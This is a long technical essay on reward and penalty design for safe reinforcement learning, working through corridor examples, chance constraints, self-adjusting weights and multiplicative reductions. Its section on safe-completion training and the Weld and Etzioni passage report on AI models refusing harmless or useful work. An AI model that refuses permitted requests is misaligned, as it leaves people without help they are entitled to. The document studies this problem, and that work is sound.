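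Under the corridor rule, an agent with these numbers would accept at most a 1-in-100,001 risk of death to shoot an alien worth 5 points. That threshold hardly ever matters on a deterministic simulator, because each sequence of moves either kills the player or doesn't. The planner discards the deadly sequences and ranks the others by points, as it would with a penalty of 5,000 or 5 million. If the game had random disturbances, almost every useful sequence might carry a risk of death above the threshold. Bandres and colleagues left such versions of the game for future work.

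### Penalties when chance plays a part

Thomas and colleagues sketched a version of their bound for random worlds. The designer picks a probability p and counts an action as acceptable if the agent can keep the total risk of failure below p after taking it. Every other action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their derivation works only if q × γ^H is greater than p. q can exceed p when there is a clear gap between acceptable and unacceptable actions, although they write that it can't, which would make this condition impossible to meet. If acceptable actions carry at most a 1% risk and all others lead to failure within ten steps at least half the time, then with rewards from 0 to 1 and γ at 0.99, a penalty of about 1.24 per step is enough. That is roughly twelve times the figure for a world without chance. Without such a gap, the derivation gives no sufficient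 penalty.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, proposed a more general formula for tasks that end at a goal or in an unsafe state. It uses two properties of the environment. The *diameter*, D, is the longest time that any policy which eventually finishes takes on average to do so. The *controllability*, K, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending, leaving out policies that are equally safe. In a deterministic world K is 1, and it falls towards 0 as chance takes over from the agent's actions. The researchers' *Minmax penalty* is

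(r_max − r_min) × D / K,

or the worst ordinary reward if that is lower still. They prove that with any larger penalty, the best-scoring policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending. Halving K doubles the penalty, because the agent pays it on many runs whatever it does, and only the small remaining difference between policies can influence its choice.

The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a particular task may need less, so their statement that every smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour is too strong. Suppose one action leads to a goal worth 1 and the other to an unsafe state worth 0. The formula gives a penalty of 1, yet the agent picks the goal without any penalty.

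Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume that a policy that never finishes has an unboundedly bad score, so this agent can't freeze. It would walk the corridor however large the penalty, as it would under the two-stage ranking of Kolobov and colleagues.

Calculating D and K requires knowledge a learning agent doesn't have. The researchers' program therefore tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as its whole method. The method adds no settings to tune, and it works with any basic learning algorithm because it changes only the rewards.

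The penalty can rise by itself when failures are hard to avoid. Suppose the highest value is 10, and the worst state leads to failure with probability f whatever the agent does, but is otherwise worth 0. If the penalty is P, the worst state has a value of −f × P, so the gap between the highest and lowest values is 10 + f × P. The penalty settles where it equals this gap, at 10/(1 − f), which is 20 when f is 50% and 100 when f is 90%.

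In the 2023 experiments, an agent crossing a small grid next to lava learned larger penalties and took longer, safer routes as the researchers made its movements more random. The researchers also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ended the episode. Agents trained with three standard methods, two of which had explicit safety constraints, still collided often. The agent that estimated its own penalty collided far less but earned lower returns.

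The method suits tasks that the agent has to finish. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, as in the corridor, the lowest value is 0 and the highest about 10, so the penalty is about equal to the value of the goal. The agent would then accept a risk of up to 50%. A designer who finds that too high would still have to choose a penalty, or a limit, by hand.

### What a penalty buys

One way to choose a penalty is to set it at a multiple of the penalty for a single step, as Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) do for bad regions in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. If the step penalty is 0.1 and the multiple is 50, the penalty for entering a bad region is 5, and in a deterministic world the agent will take up to 50 extra steps to avoid it. Leahy and colleagues multiply again for worse outcomes, so the penalty is 250 for passing through a forbidden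 region and can be 12,500 for ending the task in the wrong way.

The same reasoning works for risks. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and a fall carries a penalty of 990 and also loses the agent a goal worth 10. A fall then leaves the agent 1,000 worse off, so avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth 10, or one hundred steps. Most designers would find it easier to say whether a hundred extra steps is reasonable than to judge a penalty of 990.

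### Limits on risk

A designer can also set the acceptable risk directly. Under a *chance constraint*, the planner rejects every plan whose probability of danger exceeds a limit, then picks the remaining plan with the highest return. The ten-step corridor has a 9.56% risk, so a 5% limit rules it out and a 10% limit allows it.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) argues for such limits on the grounds that even a large penalty doesn't guarantee any bound on the probability of failure. In the corridor, a penalty does set a maximum risk that the agent will accept, but that maximum depends on the goal's value. With C at 90, it is 10% for a goal worth 10 and 50% for a goal worth 90, whereas a 10% limit stays at 10% for both. Such a limit can also select the middle of the three actions in the *Vulcan* example, which doesn't score highest at any penalty.

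In a related method, the *constrained decision process*, the designer defines costs separately from rewards, and the agent maximises its return while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. If the only cost is 1 for a failure that ends the episode, the expected cost equals the probability of failure, and the method works like a chance constraint. The two differ when costs can add up. A limit of 0.1 expected collisions allows a 10% chance of one collision or a 1% chance of ten. It rules out a plan with a 5% chance of three collisions, which a 10% chance constraint would allow.

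Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show why a penalty can't replace a failure limit above zero. The agent can stay put and earn nothing, or take an action that earns a reward but leads to failure. The limit allows the risky action 10% of the time, so the best policy takes it at random with a probability of 10%. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes the risky action, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every probability scores the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer 10%. In tests for *Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026), a planner with a single weighted score had the highest success rate in one set of tasks but broke the limit on failures. Planners that prepared for the worst case kept to the limit but rarely succeeded.

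If a 5% limit applies to the average over many runs, an agent in the corridor can meet it by randomly choosing to cross on about 52% of them, even though each crossing still carries a 9.56% risk. To protect the passenger on each trip, a designer has to apply the limit to every run separately.

Replanning can push the total risk above a planner's limit. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives the example of a car with two bends ahead and a 10% limit for the whole drive. The planner spends the full 10% on taking the first bend fast and plans to take the second slowly. If the car gets through, the planner starts again with a new 10% and takes the second bend fast too. The overall risk of a crash is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. In a fifty-step corridor, a planner that looks ten steps ahead would calculate a risk of 9.56% each time it planned, which is within a 10% limit, but the total risk would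 be 39.5%. To keep to the limit, the planner has to record how much risk it has already used.

The simplest way for a planner to account for risk along a route is to add up the risks of the steps, which slightly overstates the total. In the ten-step corridor the sum is 10%, so a planner with a 9.8% limit would reject a plan that in fact meets it. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) uses logarithms, which turn products of probabilities into sums. Each corridor step has a survival probability of 0.99 and a negative logarithm of 0.01005, so ten steps add up to 0.1005. A 10% limit corresponds to 0.1054, which allows the crossing. An ordinary route-finding program can add these numbers as if they were distances.

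### Rules that no goal can override

Setting the limit to zero turns it into a prohibition. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe a software agent that is told to reduce disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They propose two kinds of rule to prevent this. A *dont-disturb* rule, such as never deleting a file without a backup on tape, overrides the agent's goals. The goals override a *restore* rule, such as compressing files again after use, so the agent will finish a job even if it has to leave a file uncompressed.

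When an action would break a dont-disturb rule, the planner looks for a way to make it safe, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it. If it finds none, it looks for a different action, and if no safe plan exists, the agent refuses the order. The agent can always refuse, because the rules forbid only new damage, so doing nothing can't break them even if some files had no backup to begin with.

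Weld and Etzioni chose rules over numerical scores partly to save computation, since a planner can stop at the first plan that satisfies the rules instead of searching for the best one. But they assume that the agent knows the state of the world completely, that the effects of its actions are certain and that nothing else changes. If every action has a tiny chance of destroying a file, a strict prohibition works like an infinite penalty, and the agent can only refuse to act. Weld and Etzioni also considered agents that would protect people from their own mistakes, but warned that such an agent might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for danger.

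### Weights that adjust themselves

A designer who knows the acceptable risk but not the right penalty can let the program search for the penalty. The standard tool is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that rises while the agent exceeds the risk limit and falls while the agent stays below it. Thomas and colleagues compared their own method with several that work this way.

Suppose an agent faces the ten-step corridor repeatedly under a 5% limit. While the weight is below 94.6, the agent crosses every time and falls in 9.56% of runs, which is above the limit, so the weight rises. Above 94.6, the agent waits and never falls, so the weight drops again. The weight eventually settles around 94.6, and the agent crosses in about 52% of runs. It meets the limit on average because it waits in the other runs, not because any crossing is safer. Under a 10% limit, the weight would fall to zero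 and the agent would always cross.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the weight after every decision, using what actually happened instead of an estimated risk. In its cautious form, where a larger weight w means more caution, their rule is

new w = w + η × (loss − ε).

The loss lies between 0 and 1, ε is the average loss that the designer accepts, and η sets the size of the adjustments to the weight. With ε at 0.05 and η at 100, a loss of 1 raises the weight by 95 and a step without loss lowers it by 5. Nineteen steps without loss therefore cancel the increase from one loss, which keeps the average near one loss in twenty steps.

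The researchers prove that after t steps the average loss is at most ε plus a constant divided by t. The constant depends on how far the weight starts from a safe setting and how long a safe setting takes to work. If the constant is 10 and ε is 5%, the bound is 15% after a hundred steps and 6% after a thousand. The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the agent's predictions, or even about whether the future resembles the past. It requires the decisions to be *eventually safe*, meaning that some sufficiently cautious setting brings the average loss down to ε within a fixed number of steps. A fast-moving robot, for example, may need several steps to avoid a person.

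In one simulation, a robot crossing a busy area was penalised for getting close to people, with the aim of keeping it an average of two metres away. The parameter η controlled how much the weight on this penalty changed. When η was close to zero, the weight hardly changed and the robot ran into people, but the robot avoided collisions when η was large enough.

Because the weight rises only after a loss, this method suits near misses better than deaths. During a long period without losses, the weight falls until something goes wrong again. Agents that learn which states are dangerous have a similar problem, which Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call the *safety paradox* in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. As the agent becomes safer, it produces fewer failures to learn from, so its estimate of which states are safe gets worse, which makes its behaviour less safe.

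### When no plan meets the limit

Refusing to act works as a fallback only if doing nothing stays within the designer's risk limit. A car on a motorway doesn't have that option when another driver swerves into its lane, and every remaining manoeuvre may exceed that limit. A planner that rejects them all has no instruction to send to the steering and brakes.

*Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2021) lets the planner exceed the limit, but with a large penalty. The designer adds a *slack variable*, the amount by which a plan overshoots the limit, and subtracts a large multiple of it from the plan's score. If some plan meets the limit, the penalty favors keeping the slack at zero. If none does, the planner picks the least unsafe option.

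The agent under the crumbling ceiling has a risk limit of 5% over the next fifty steps. Crossing to a safe goal carries a 9.56% risk and waiting carries 13.95%, so the limit rules out both. If the planner instead subtracts 10,000 times the risk above the limit, crossing loses about 456 and waiting about 895, so the agent crosses. A planner that refuses to act when no option meets the limit would leave the agent under the ceiling, where the risk is higher.

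## Multiplying a plan's score down instead of subtracting

A fixed penalty can exceed everything a plan might earn, which is how it pushes a useful plan below waiting. A reduction can't do this as long as scores are never negative. If a plan has a return of R and the designer multiplies it by 1 − p, the probability that nothing goes wrong, then

(1 − p) × R = R − p × R.

The right-hand side is the penalty rule with C equal to R, so a reduction is a penalty that grows with the plan's value. Since p is never more than 1, the deduction is never more than R, and the score never falls below 0. For example, a plan worth 10 can lose at most 10, and a plan worth 1,000 can lose at most 1,000.

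The same is true of harsher factors. A factor f lowers the score by (1 − f) × R, the same amount as a penalty of (1 − f) × R/p. A penalised agent freezes once C exceeds R/p, and the equivalent penalty is always below R/p when f is above 0. A reduction can rank a dangerous plan below a safe one, but not below a waiting option that scores 0.

### A corridor with a safe detour

Suppose the corridor now has a detour that carries no danger. It takes longer, so the goal is worth only 8 by that route. Multiplying 10 by the corridor's survival probability of 0.9044 gives 9.04. This first multiplication adds no extra caution, because it only accounts for the runs in which the agent falls and never collects the reward. Each further multiplication makes the planner more cautious:

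| Times multiplied | Score of the corridor | Equivalent penalty for a fall | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.04 | 0 | Corridor |
| 2 | 8.18 | 9.0 | Corridor |
| 3 | 7.40 | 17.2 | Detour |
| 10 | 3.66 | 56.3 | Detour |
| 50 | 0.07 | 93.9 | Detour |

If someone closes the detour, the planner in every row walks the corridor, because even 0.07 is more than 0. The equivalent penalty approaches 94.6, the freezing threshold, but never reaches it.

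With a penalty between about 10.9 and 94.6, the agent would behave as it does with three multiplications, taking the detour when it is open and the corridor when it is not. But the designer would have to find that range, which changes with the length of the corridor. With a reduction, the designer can be too cautious about the corridor without stopping the agent altogether.

Reductions can also lead an agent to choose options that it wouldn't choose under any penalty. In the earlier example of an agent that can run (an average return of 10 with a 10% chance of danger) or creep (4 with a 5% chance), increasing the penalty made the agent switch directly from running to waiting. If the designer instead multiplies each return by the probability of safety k times, running scores 10 × 0.9^k and creeping scores 4 × 0.95^k. The agent then switches from running to creeping at k = 17 and never chooses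 to wait.

All this assumes that waiting scores exactly 0. If the agent could earn 1 by staying where it is, 23 multiplications would bring the corridor's score below 1, and the agent would stay. The guarantee also fails if the designer reduces only the reward for the goal and subtracts other costs, such as energy, in full. And when the goal lies beyond the horizon, a five-step plan with a return of 0 still scores 0 after any multiplication, so it ties with waiting.

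### Walking into near-certain disaster

Multiplying a plan's score down keeps the agent from freezing, but it also keeps the agent from giving up on a plan that will probably fail. If the chance of a fall rises from 1% to 30% per step, the agent gets through all ten steps only 2.8% of the time. The corridor still scores 0.28, and staying put scores 0, so without a detour the planner takes the corridor despite a 97% chance of a fall. Further multiplications shrink the score but leave it positive. A penalty of just 0.3 would have kept the agent where it was.

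With the detour open, the planner enters this corridor only if the prize is large enough. Against a safe alternative worth 8, the prize must exceed about 283 if the planner multiplies once, about 10,000 if it multiplies twice and about 355,000 if it multiplies three times. A large prize can also outweigh a fixed penalty. When C is 10,000, the agent enters the same corridor once the prize exceeds about 344,000.

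The more serious difference is that a reduction can deduct no more than the value of the prize, however bad the harm. Suppose a delivery robot might injure a bystander. The injury is equally bad whether the parcel holds a sandwich or a transplant organ, and a fixed penalty deducts the same amount in both cases. With a reduction, the robot will take any risk short of certainty to deliver a sandwich if its only alternative is to wait. Reductions suit dangers that mainly threaten the task itself, such as a robot getting stuck or a shipment getting lost, but they are a poor way to represent harm to anyone else.

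### When scores are negative

Many planning problems consist mostly of penalties, such as for time or fuel use, so every plan has a negative return. Multiplying a negative return by a factor below 1 raises it, which favors dangerous plans. Suppose a safe route scores −10 and another route scores −12 and carries a 50% chance of danger. If the planner multiplies each score by the probability of safety, the safe route stays at −10 and the other rises to −6. The planner then picks the second route, although it has the larger penalties and is more dangerous. A route certain to end in disaster would score 0 and rank above both.

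Bührer, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiplicative Value Function for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, repair this by shifting the scores before they multiply. They subtract the lowest value of any state, multiply the result by the probability of safety, and add the lowest value back:

V_mult = (V − V_min) × (1 − Φ) + V_min.

Here V is the expected return if the agent ignores the safety constraint, Φ is the predicted probability of breaking it, and V_min is the lowest V of any state. If V_min is −20, the safe route keeps its score of −10 and the dangerous one gets (−12 + 20) × 0.5 − 20 = −16. Danger now lowers the score, and a plan certain to break the constraint gets −20, the lowest possible score.

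Rearranging the formula gives (1 − Φ) × V + Φ × V_min. This is a weighted average that gives a disaster the same value as the worst state the agent could otherwise be in. The shift therefore makes freezing possible again. Suppose a different room in the same building has a value of −100. Crossing the corridor then scores (10 + 100) × 0.9044 − 100, or about −0.5, so an agent that can score 0 by waiting stays where it is. The agent stops crossing when V_min falls below −94.6, the same threshold as for a penalty, because V_min takes the place of −C. The agent's behavior in the corridor can therefore depend on a room it has no reason to visit.

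Bührer and colleagues separate reward from danger because the combined value is hard to learn. A learning agent usually has a *critic*, which estimates the return to expect from each state. Close to an obstacle, the true value drops abruptly, and a single critic has trouble learning such sharp edges. They therefore train two critics. The reward critic learns the returns as if there were no constraint, and the safety critic learns the probability that the agent will break the constraint. In the corridor, the first would learn 10 and the second 9.56%, and multiplying 10 by the remaining 90.44% gives the ordinary average of 9.04. The multiplication makes that average easier to learn but adds no caution beyond what the average already includes.

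They built the method into two widely used learning algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization and Soft Actor-Critic, and tested it in four simulated environments, including standard control problems with added safety constraints and navigation tasks in which a robot sees camera images or laser scans. The methods they compared it with included a version of Soft Actor-Critic that uses a Lagrange multiplier, the self-adjusting penalty weight. They report that training was more stable and needed less experience, and that the value estimates matched the obstacles better. A wheeled robot trained only in simulation then navigated a real cluttered room, with moving objects and a person in it, without further training. They leave a theoretical justification to future work.

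### Cancelling rewards earned unsafely

SCPO multiplies each reward by the probability of staying safe from then on. An unsafe action can still earn its reward under this method, so even the first multiplication changes the score. Mhamed and Gu illustrate the effect of raising the probability to a power k with two actions: a risky one that earns 100 and leads to a violation half the time, and a safe one that earns 10. At k = 1, the risky action scores higher, with 50. At k = 4, its score falls to 6.25, below that of the safe action. The two scores are equal at a k of about 3.3. The right power depends on how far apart the rewards are, so if the risky action earned 1,000, it would still score higher at k = 4.

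"Safe" here means that the total cost of a run stays within a limit, so the agent has to track how much of the limit it has used. In one of Mhamed and Gu's examples, a run lasts ten steps, the limit is 5, and one of two states costs 1 per step. The best policy stays in the costly state for five steps and then leaves. An agent that sees only its current state can't tell the fifth step from the sixth, so Mhamed and Gu add the running total to the description of the state. A planner that replans under a risk budget also needs a running total.

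They also state a theorem that if rewards are never negative and k is infinite, every best-scoring policy is perfectly safe. The corridor with a detour is a counterexample if the agent collects its reward on arrival, after the last dangerous step. Nothing dangerous then lies ahead, so the factor is 1 at any k. Crossing keeps its average of 9.04 and beats the detour, which scores 8. The factor cancels rewards earned before or during a danger, but not those earned afterwards. A look-ahead planner can avoid the problem by calculating one factor for the whole plan from the starting point and applying it to every reward.

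To handle negative rewards, SCPO adds a constant to the reward at every step, large enough that no reward is below zero. Unlike the shift in Bührer and colleagues' formula, this constant stays in the total and accumulates with each step. Suppose the reward is -0.1 for each step of walking and 0 for each step of waiting, and the run ends when the agent reaches the goal. Adding 0.1 to every reward raises walking to 0 and waiting to 0.1. The agent then gets 10 for waiting a hundred steps but only about 9 for crossing, so it waits.

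The probability of safety doesn't show how bad a violation would be. Two actions may each be safe 90% of the time, although one causes far more damage than the other when it goes wrong. Mhamed and Gu therefore combine the reduction with a penalty. If Q is the probability of staying safe and c is the cost at that step, the adjusted reward is

r × Q^k − β × (1 − Q^k) × c,

where β sets the weight of the penalty. For a perfectly safe action, Q is 1 and the penalty disappears. For a hopeless one, Q is 0 and only the penalty remains, so the agent can still learn to do less damage. This matters at the start of training, when a random policy may break the limit on every run. But the second term can take a score below zero, and then waiting may become the best plan again.

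Mhamed and Gu compared SCPO with several established methods for safe learning on four simulated tasks with a rolling ball. SCPO had consistently lower costs during training and got below the limit sooner. Its final returns were similar to those of the other methods on most tasks and clearly higher on one, in which the ball has to gather objects. These results are only modest evidence for SCPO because they average just four training runs per task, all with the same simple agent.

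### Logarithms and factors of zero

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so multiplying a score by a factor below 1 becomes subtracting a penalty. Taking the logarithm of every plan's final score leaves the ranking unchanged, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The corridor's 10 has a natural logarithm of 2.303, and each multiplication by the survival probability subtracts 0.1005 from it. The detour's 8 has a logarithm of 2.079, which is 0.223 lower. Two multiplications subtract 0.201, so the planner still chooses the corridor, but three subtract 0.302, so it switches to the detour.

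On this scale the penalty no longer depends on the size of the prize. Waiting earns 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no finite penalty can bring another plan's score down to that level. The planner must average the possible outcomes before taking the logarithm. If it took the logarithm of each outcome first, any plan with even a small chance of earning 0 would score minus infinity.

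A factor of zero works like an infinite penalty. If every useful plan has a factor of zero, the planner has no basis for choosing between plans. For example, if the designer sets the factor to 0 for any plan with more than a 5% risk, crossing and waiting under the crumbling ceiling both score 0.

Mhamed and Gu give an example in which no policy is safe more than 70% of the time. One action earns 100 and is safe half the time, and the other earns 10 and is safe 70% of the time. Each action's score is its reward multiplied by its probability of being safe, raised to the power k. The riskier action scores higher at k = 4, but the safer one scores higher at k = 8, by 0.58 to 0.39. At an infinite k, both score 0. Very large finite powers cause a milder version of this problem for an agent that learns from its rewards. At k = 50 the safer action still ranks first, but it keeps only about one fifty-millionth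 of its reward, which gives the agent almost no signal to learn from.

### Helpfulness times safety

OpenAI used a reduction to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier ChatGPT models learned to judge each request as safe or unsafe and then either comply fully or refuse. That works for openly malicious requests but poorly for *dual-use* ones, where the same information could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. The researchers asked OpenAI's earlier model o3 for technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It fully answered one version of the question but refused another that sounded slightly more suspicious, although the requested information was the same.

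The new method, *safe-completion training*, scores the answer instead of the request. In a first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two grading models score each response from 0 to 1, and the reward is

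reward = helpfulness × safety.

A response that fully complies with OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and borderline cases fall in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by offering safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Some invented scores show how the product differs from a sum:

| Response to a dangerous request | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
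|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Instructions with some details removed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Under the sum, a model earns a full point for refusing everything, so designers who use sums have to correct for this separately. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, adds weighted scores for safety and helpfulness and subtracts a penalty whenever the model refuses a harmless request. Multiplying the scores makes this penalty unnecessary, because a refusal that scores zero for helpfulness also scores zero overall.

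The useful alternative has the same role here as the detour in the corridor. Without it, the model would have little to lose by being unsafe, since a bare refusal scores no better than the most dangerous answer. An answer with a safety score of only 0.1 would beat the refusal. Even with the alternative, the model can gain by taking a risk. A full answer with a 70% chance of a perfect safety score and a 30% chance of a zero averages 0.7, which beats the safe alternative's 0.6. But helpfulness can't exceed 1, so no answer is helpful enough to outweigh a near-certain violation when an alternative worth 0.6 is available.

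Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT with four responses to each. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Among its safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than 1 point on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with suitable alternatives scores up to 3. The safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

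GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison between the smaller models is better evidence about the method.

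Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, agreed with the automatic graders. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the responses from the smaller safe-completion model as safe, compared with 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. Safe-completion training also reduced the share of clearly unsafe responses by a third.

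None of this isolates the effect of multiplying, because the two versions of the smaller model also learned from different example responses, and only one of them earned rewards for offering alternatives. Yuan and colleagues don't report a test that trains one model on the product of the two scores and another on a weighted sum of the same scores, which would isolate the effect.

OpenAI was still evaluating its models on safe completions in late 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate evaluations for users under 18 and for models acting as agents. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) finds that safety training still often makes models less helpful on harmless prompts. It proposes rewarding a model both for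 considering the dangerous interpretations of a request and for returning to a safe answer.

A reward can also work as a gate, which multiplies a score by 0 or 1. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), a model first writes a plan that identifies the threat in a request and then answers. A safe answer earns 2 points if the plan is correct and loses half a point if it is wrong, so a model can't do well by refusing everything without recognising the threat. An unsafe answer loses 2 points after a correct plan but gets 0 after a wrong one. Any answer after a plan in the wrong format also gets 0. This is the sign problem again, because 0 is higher than −0.5. If the gate were the whole reward, a model that had written a wrong plan would score higher for an unsafe answer than for a safe one. The full reward adds separate terms for safety and format, which must be large enough to reverse that ranking.

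## Rewards for reaching a goal and rewards for staying safe

An agent can freeze even when its designer uses only positive rewards. Suppose the agent in the corridor still gets 10 for reaching the far end, but the designer, worried about falls, adds a reward of 0.5 for every step the agent survives. An episode lasts at most fifty steps and ends early if the agent falls or arrives. Waiting for the whole episode earns 50 × 0.5 = 25, while setting out at once earns about 13.8 on average (about 4.7 in survival rewards and 9.04 for the goal), so the agent waits.

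The agent has to move to earn the 10, but it can earn the 0.5 by standing still. Its choice depends on whether waiting collects the reward, not on whether the reward is positive or negative. If the designer gave 0.5 for each step forward instead of each step survived, crossing would still score 13.8 and waiting would score 0. Deducting 0.5 per step would also make the agent cross, because waiting would score −25 and crossing about 4.3.

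The timing of the reward also matters. A single bonus of 25 at the end of every safe episode gives a waiting agent the same total as fifty rewards of 0.5. But with the single bonus, an agent that crosses safely gets the full 25 however early it arrives, so crossing scores 31.7 and beats waiting.

With the reward of 0.5 per step, the best plan is to wait for forty steps and cross in the last ten, which scores 20 + 13.8 = 33.8. If the fifty steps are a real deadline, the agent sets off with ten steps left. But a planner that always looks fifty steps ahead gets a new deadline each time it replans. Its best plan is always to leave in forty steps, so it never leaves. Without discounting, even a survival reward of 0.001 has this effect, because waiting adds to the total score without lowering the score for the crossing itself.

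### How much the goal has to be worth

Discounting gives the agent a reason to arrive early. With a discount factor γ, an agent that collects a survival reward b at every step forever receives a total of b/(1 − γ). *Reward function and initial values*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, shows that the reward for the goal has to exceed this total. Otherwise, an agent following the best policy wanders at random and avoids the goal whenever it comes close. With b at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the goal reward must be more than 50. In the corridor it must be about 55, because the agent may fall on the way and discounting reduces the reward for arriving. If the goal reward is 10, the agent heads for the goal only when b is below about 0.09.

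Designers often just pick a large number, such as 9999, for the goal. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents*, point out that this fails if other states have similarly large rewards. They calculate how large the number must be for a look-ahead planner that has to reach its goal within J steps. They assume that the world is deterministic, the model is accurate and no reward is negative. It is then enough that

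γ^J × (reward for the goal) > the discounted total of any plan that misses the goal.

If other states give rewards of up to 0.5 per step and J is 50, the goal reward must exceed 25 without discounting, about 33 when γ is 0.99, and about 965 when γ is 0.9. These figures are often higher than necessary because the formula assumes that the agent reaches the goal at the last possible step and receives no reward on the way.

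However, the formula ensures only that the best plan includes the goal, and a planner that replans repeatedly may never carry out that plan. Suppose the planner looks fifty steps ahead, γ is 0.99, reaching the goal earns a reward of 40, every step earns 0.5, and the agent stops when it arrives. The goal reward exceeds the bound of 33, but postponing arrival by one step gains about 0.5 and loses only 1% of 40, or 0.4. The best plan therefore arrives at the fiftieth step. If the planner looks fifty steps ahead each time it replans, it keeps postponing arrival and the agent never reaches the goal. The designer can prevent this by shortening the horizon as the deadline approaches, or by making the goal reward greater than 50, as Matignon and colleagues' condition requires.

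An and colleagues also consider several goals ranked by preference. Each goal must be worth more than J times the next one down, since the agent might otherwise do better by collecting the lesser reward at every step. With fifty steps and no discounting, J is 50, so if the least-preferred goal is worth 26, the next must be worth more than 1,300 and the one above it more than 65,000.

### Adding a constant to every step

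A constant added to every step favours longer episodes if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative, because most programs give no reward after an episode ends. If the corridor agent kept receiving 0.5 per step until the fiftieth step, even after a fall, every plan would gain 25 and crossing would again score 9.04 more than waiting. But the survival reward would no longer discourage falls.

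The textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, by Russell and Norvig, shows how much a constant can change. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. It starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other 20% of the time. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Every other square pays the same reward per step, and the best policy depends on its size:

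| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round instead of the shortcut past the bad exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of slipping into the bad exit |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges.

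From the start, the bad exit is four moves away and the good exit is five. The good exit's reward is 2 higher, but because of the slips, the extra move takes about 1.25 attempts on average. At −1.6284 per attempt, that lowers the total reward by about 2.04, so going to the good exit is no longer better.

At the cautious end, an agent next to the bad exit walks into the wall on the other side. It stays put 80% of the time and otherwise slips up or down, away from danger. It needs five attempts on average to get away, for a total reward of −0.1 at −0.02 per step. Walking towards the good exit would be quicker, but each attempt would carry a 10% chance of slipping into the bad one.

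In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, lecture notes on this grid, Gao (2021) observes that the policy becomes more conservative as conditions improve. A designer might therefore raise the step reward to make an agent more careful. This works up to zero, but with any reward above zero the agent never finishes. It can bump into walls indefinitely, so it doesn't need a separate waiting action.

### Survival bonuses and imitation

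In simulated walking and hopping tasks, where a fall ends the episode, designers often deliberately add a survival bonus. Staying upright is a large part of the skill, so the bonus rewards much of what they want the agent to learn. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that such a bonus can also hide that the rest of the reward isn't working.

In *adversarial imitation learning*, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without being told the expert's reward. A second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a given action came from the expert. The agent gets more reward when its actions look more like the expert's. A common reward is −log(1 − D), which is positive for any D between 0 and 1, so the agent gets some reward for every step it keeps going.

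To test how much this matters, the researchers used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. Every action then earned the same reward, which carried no information about the expert. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent that learned by copying the expert's actions directly.

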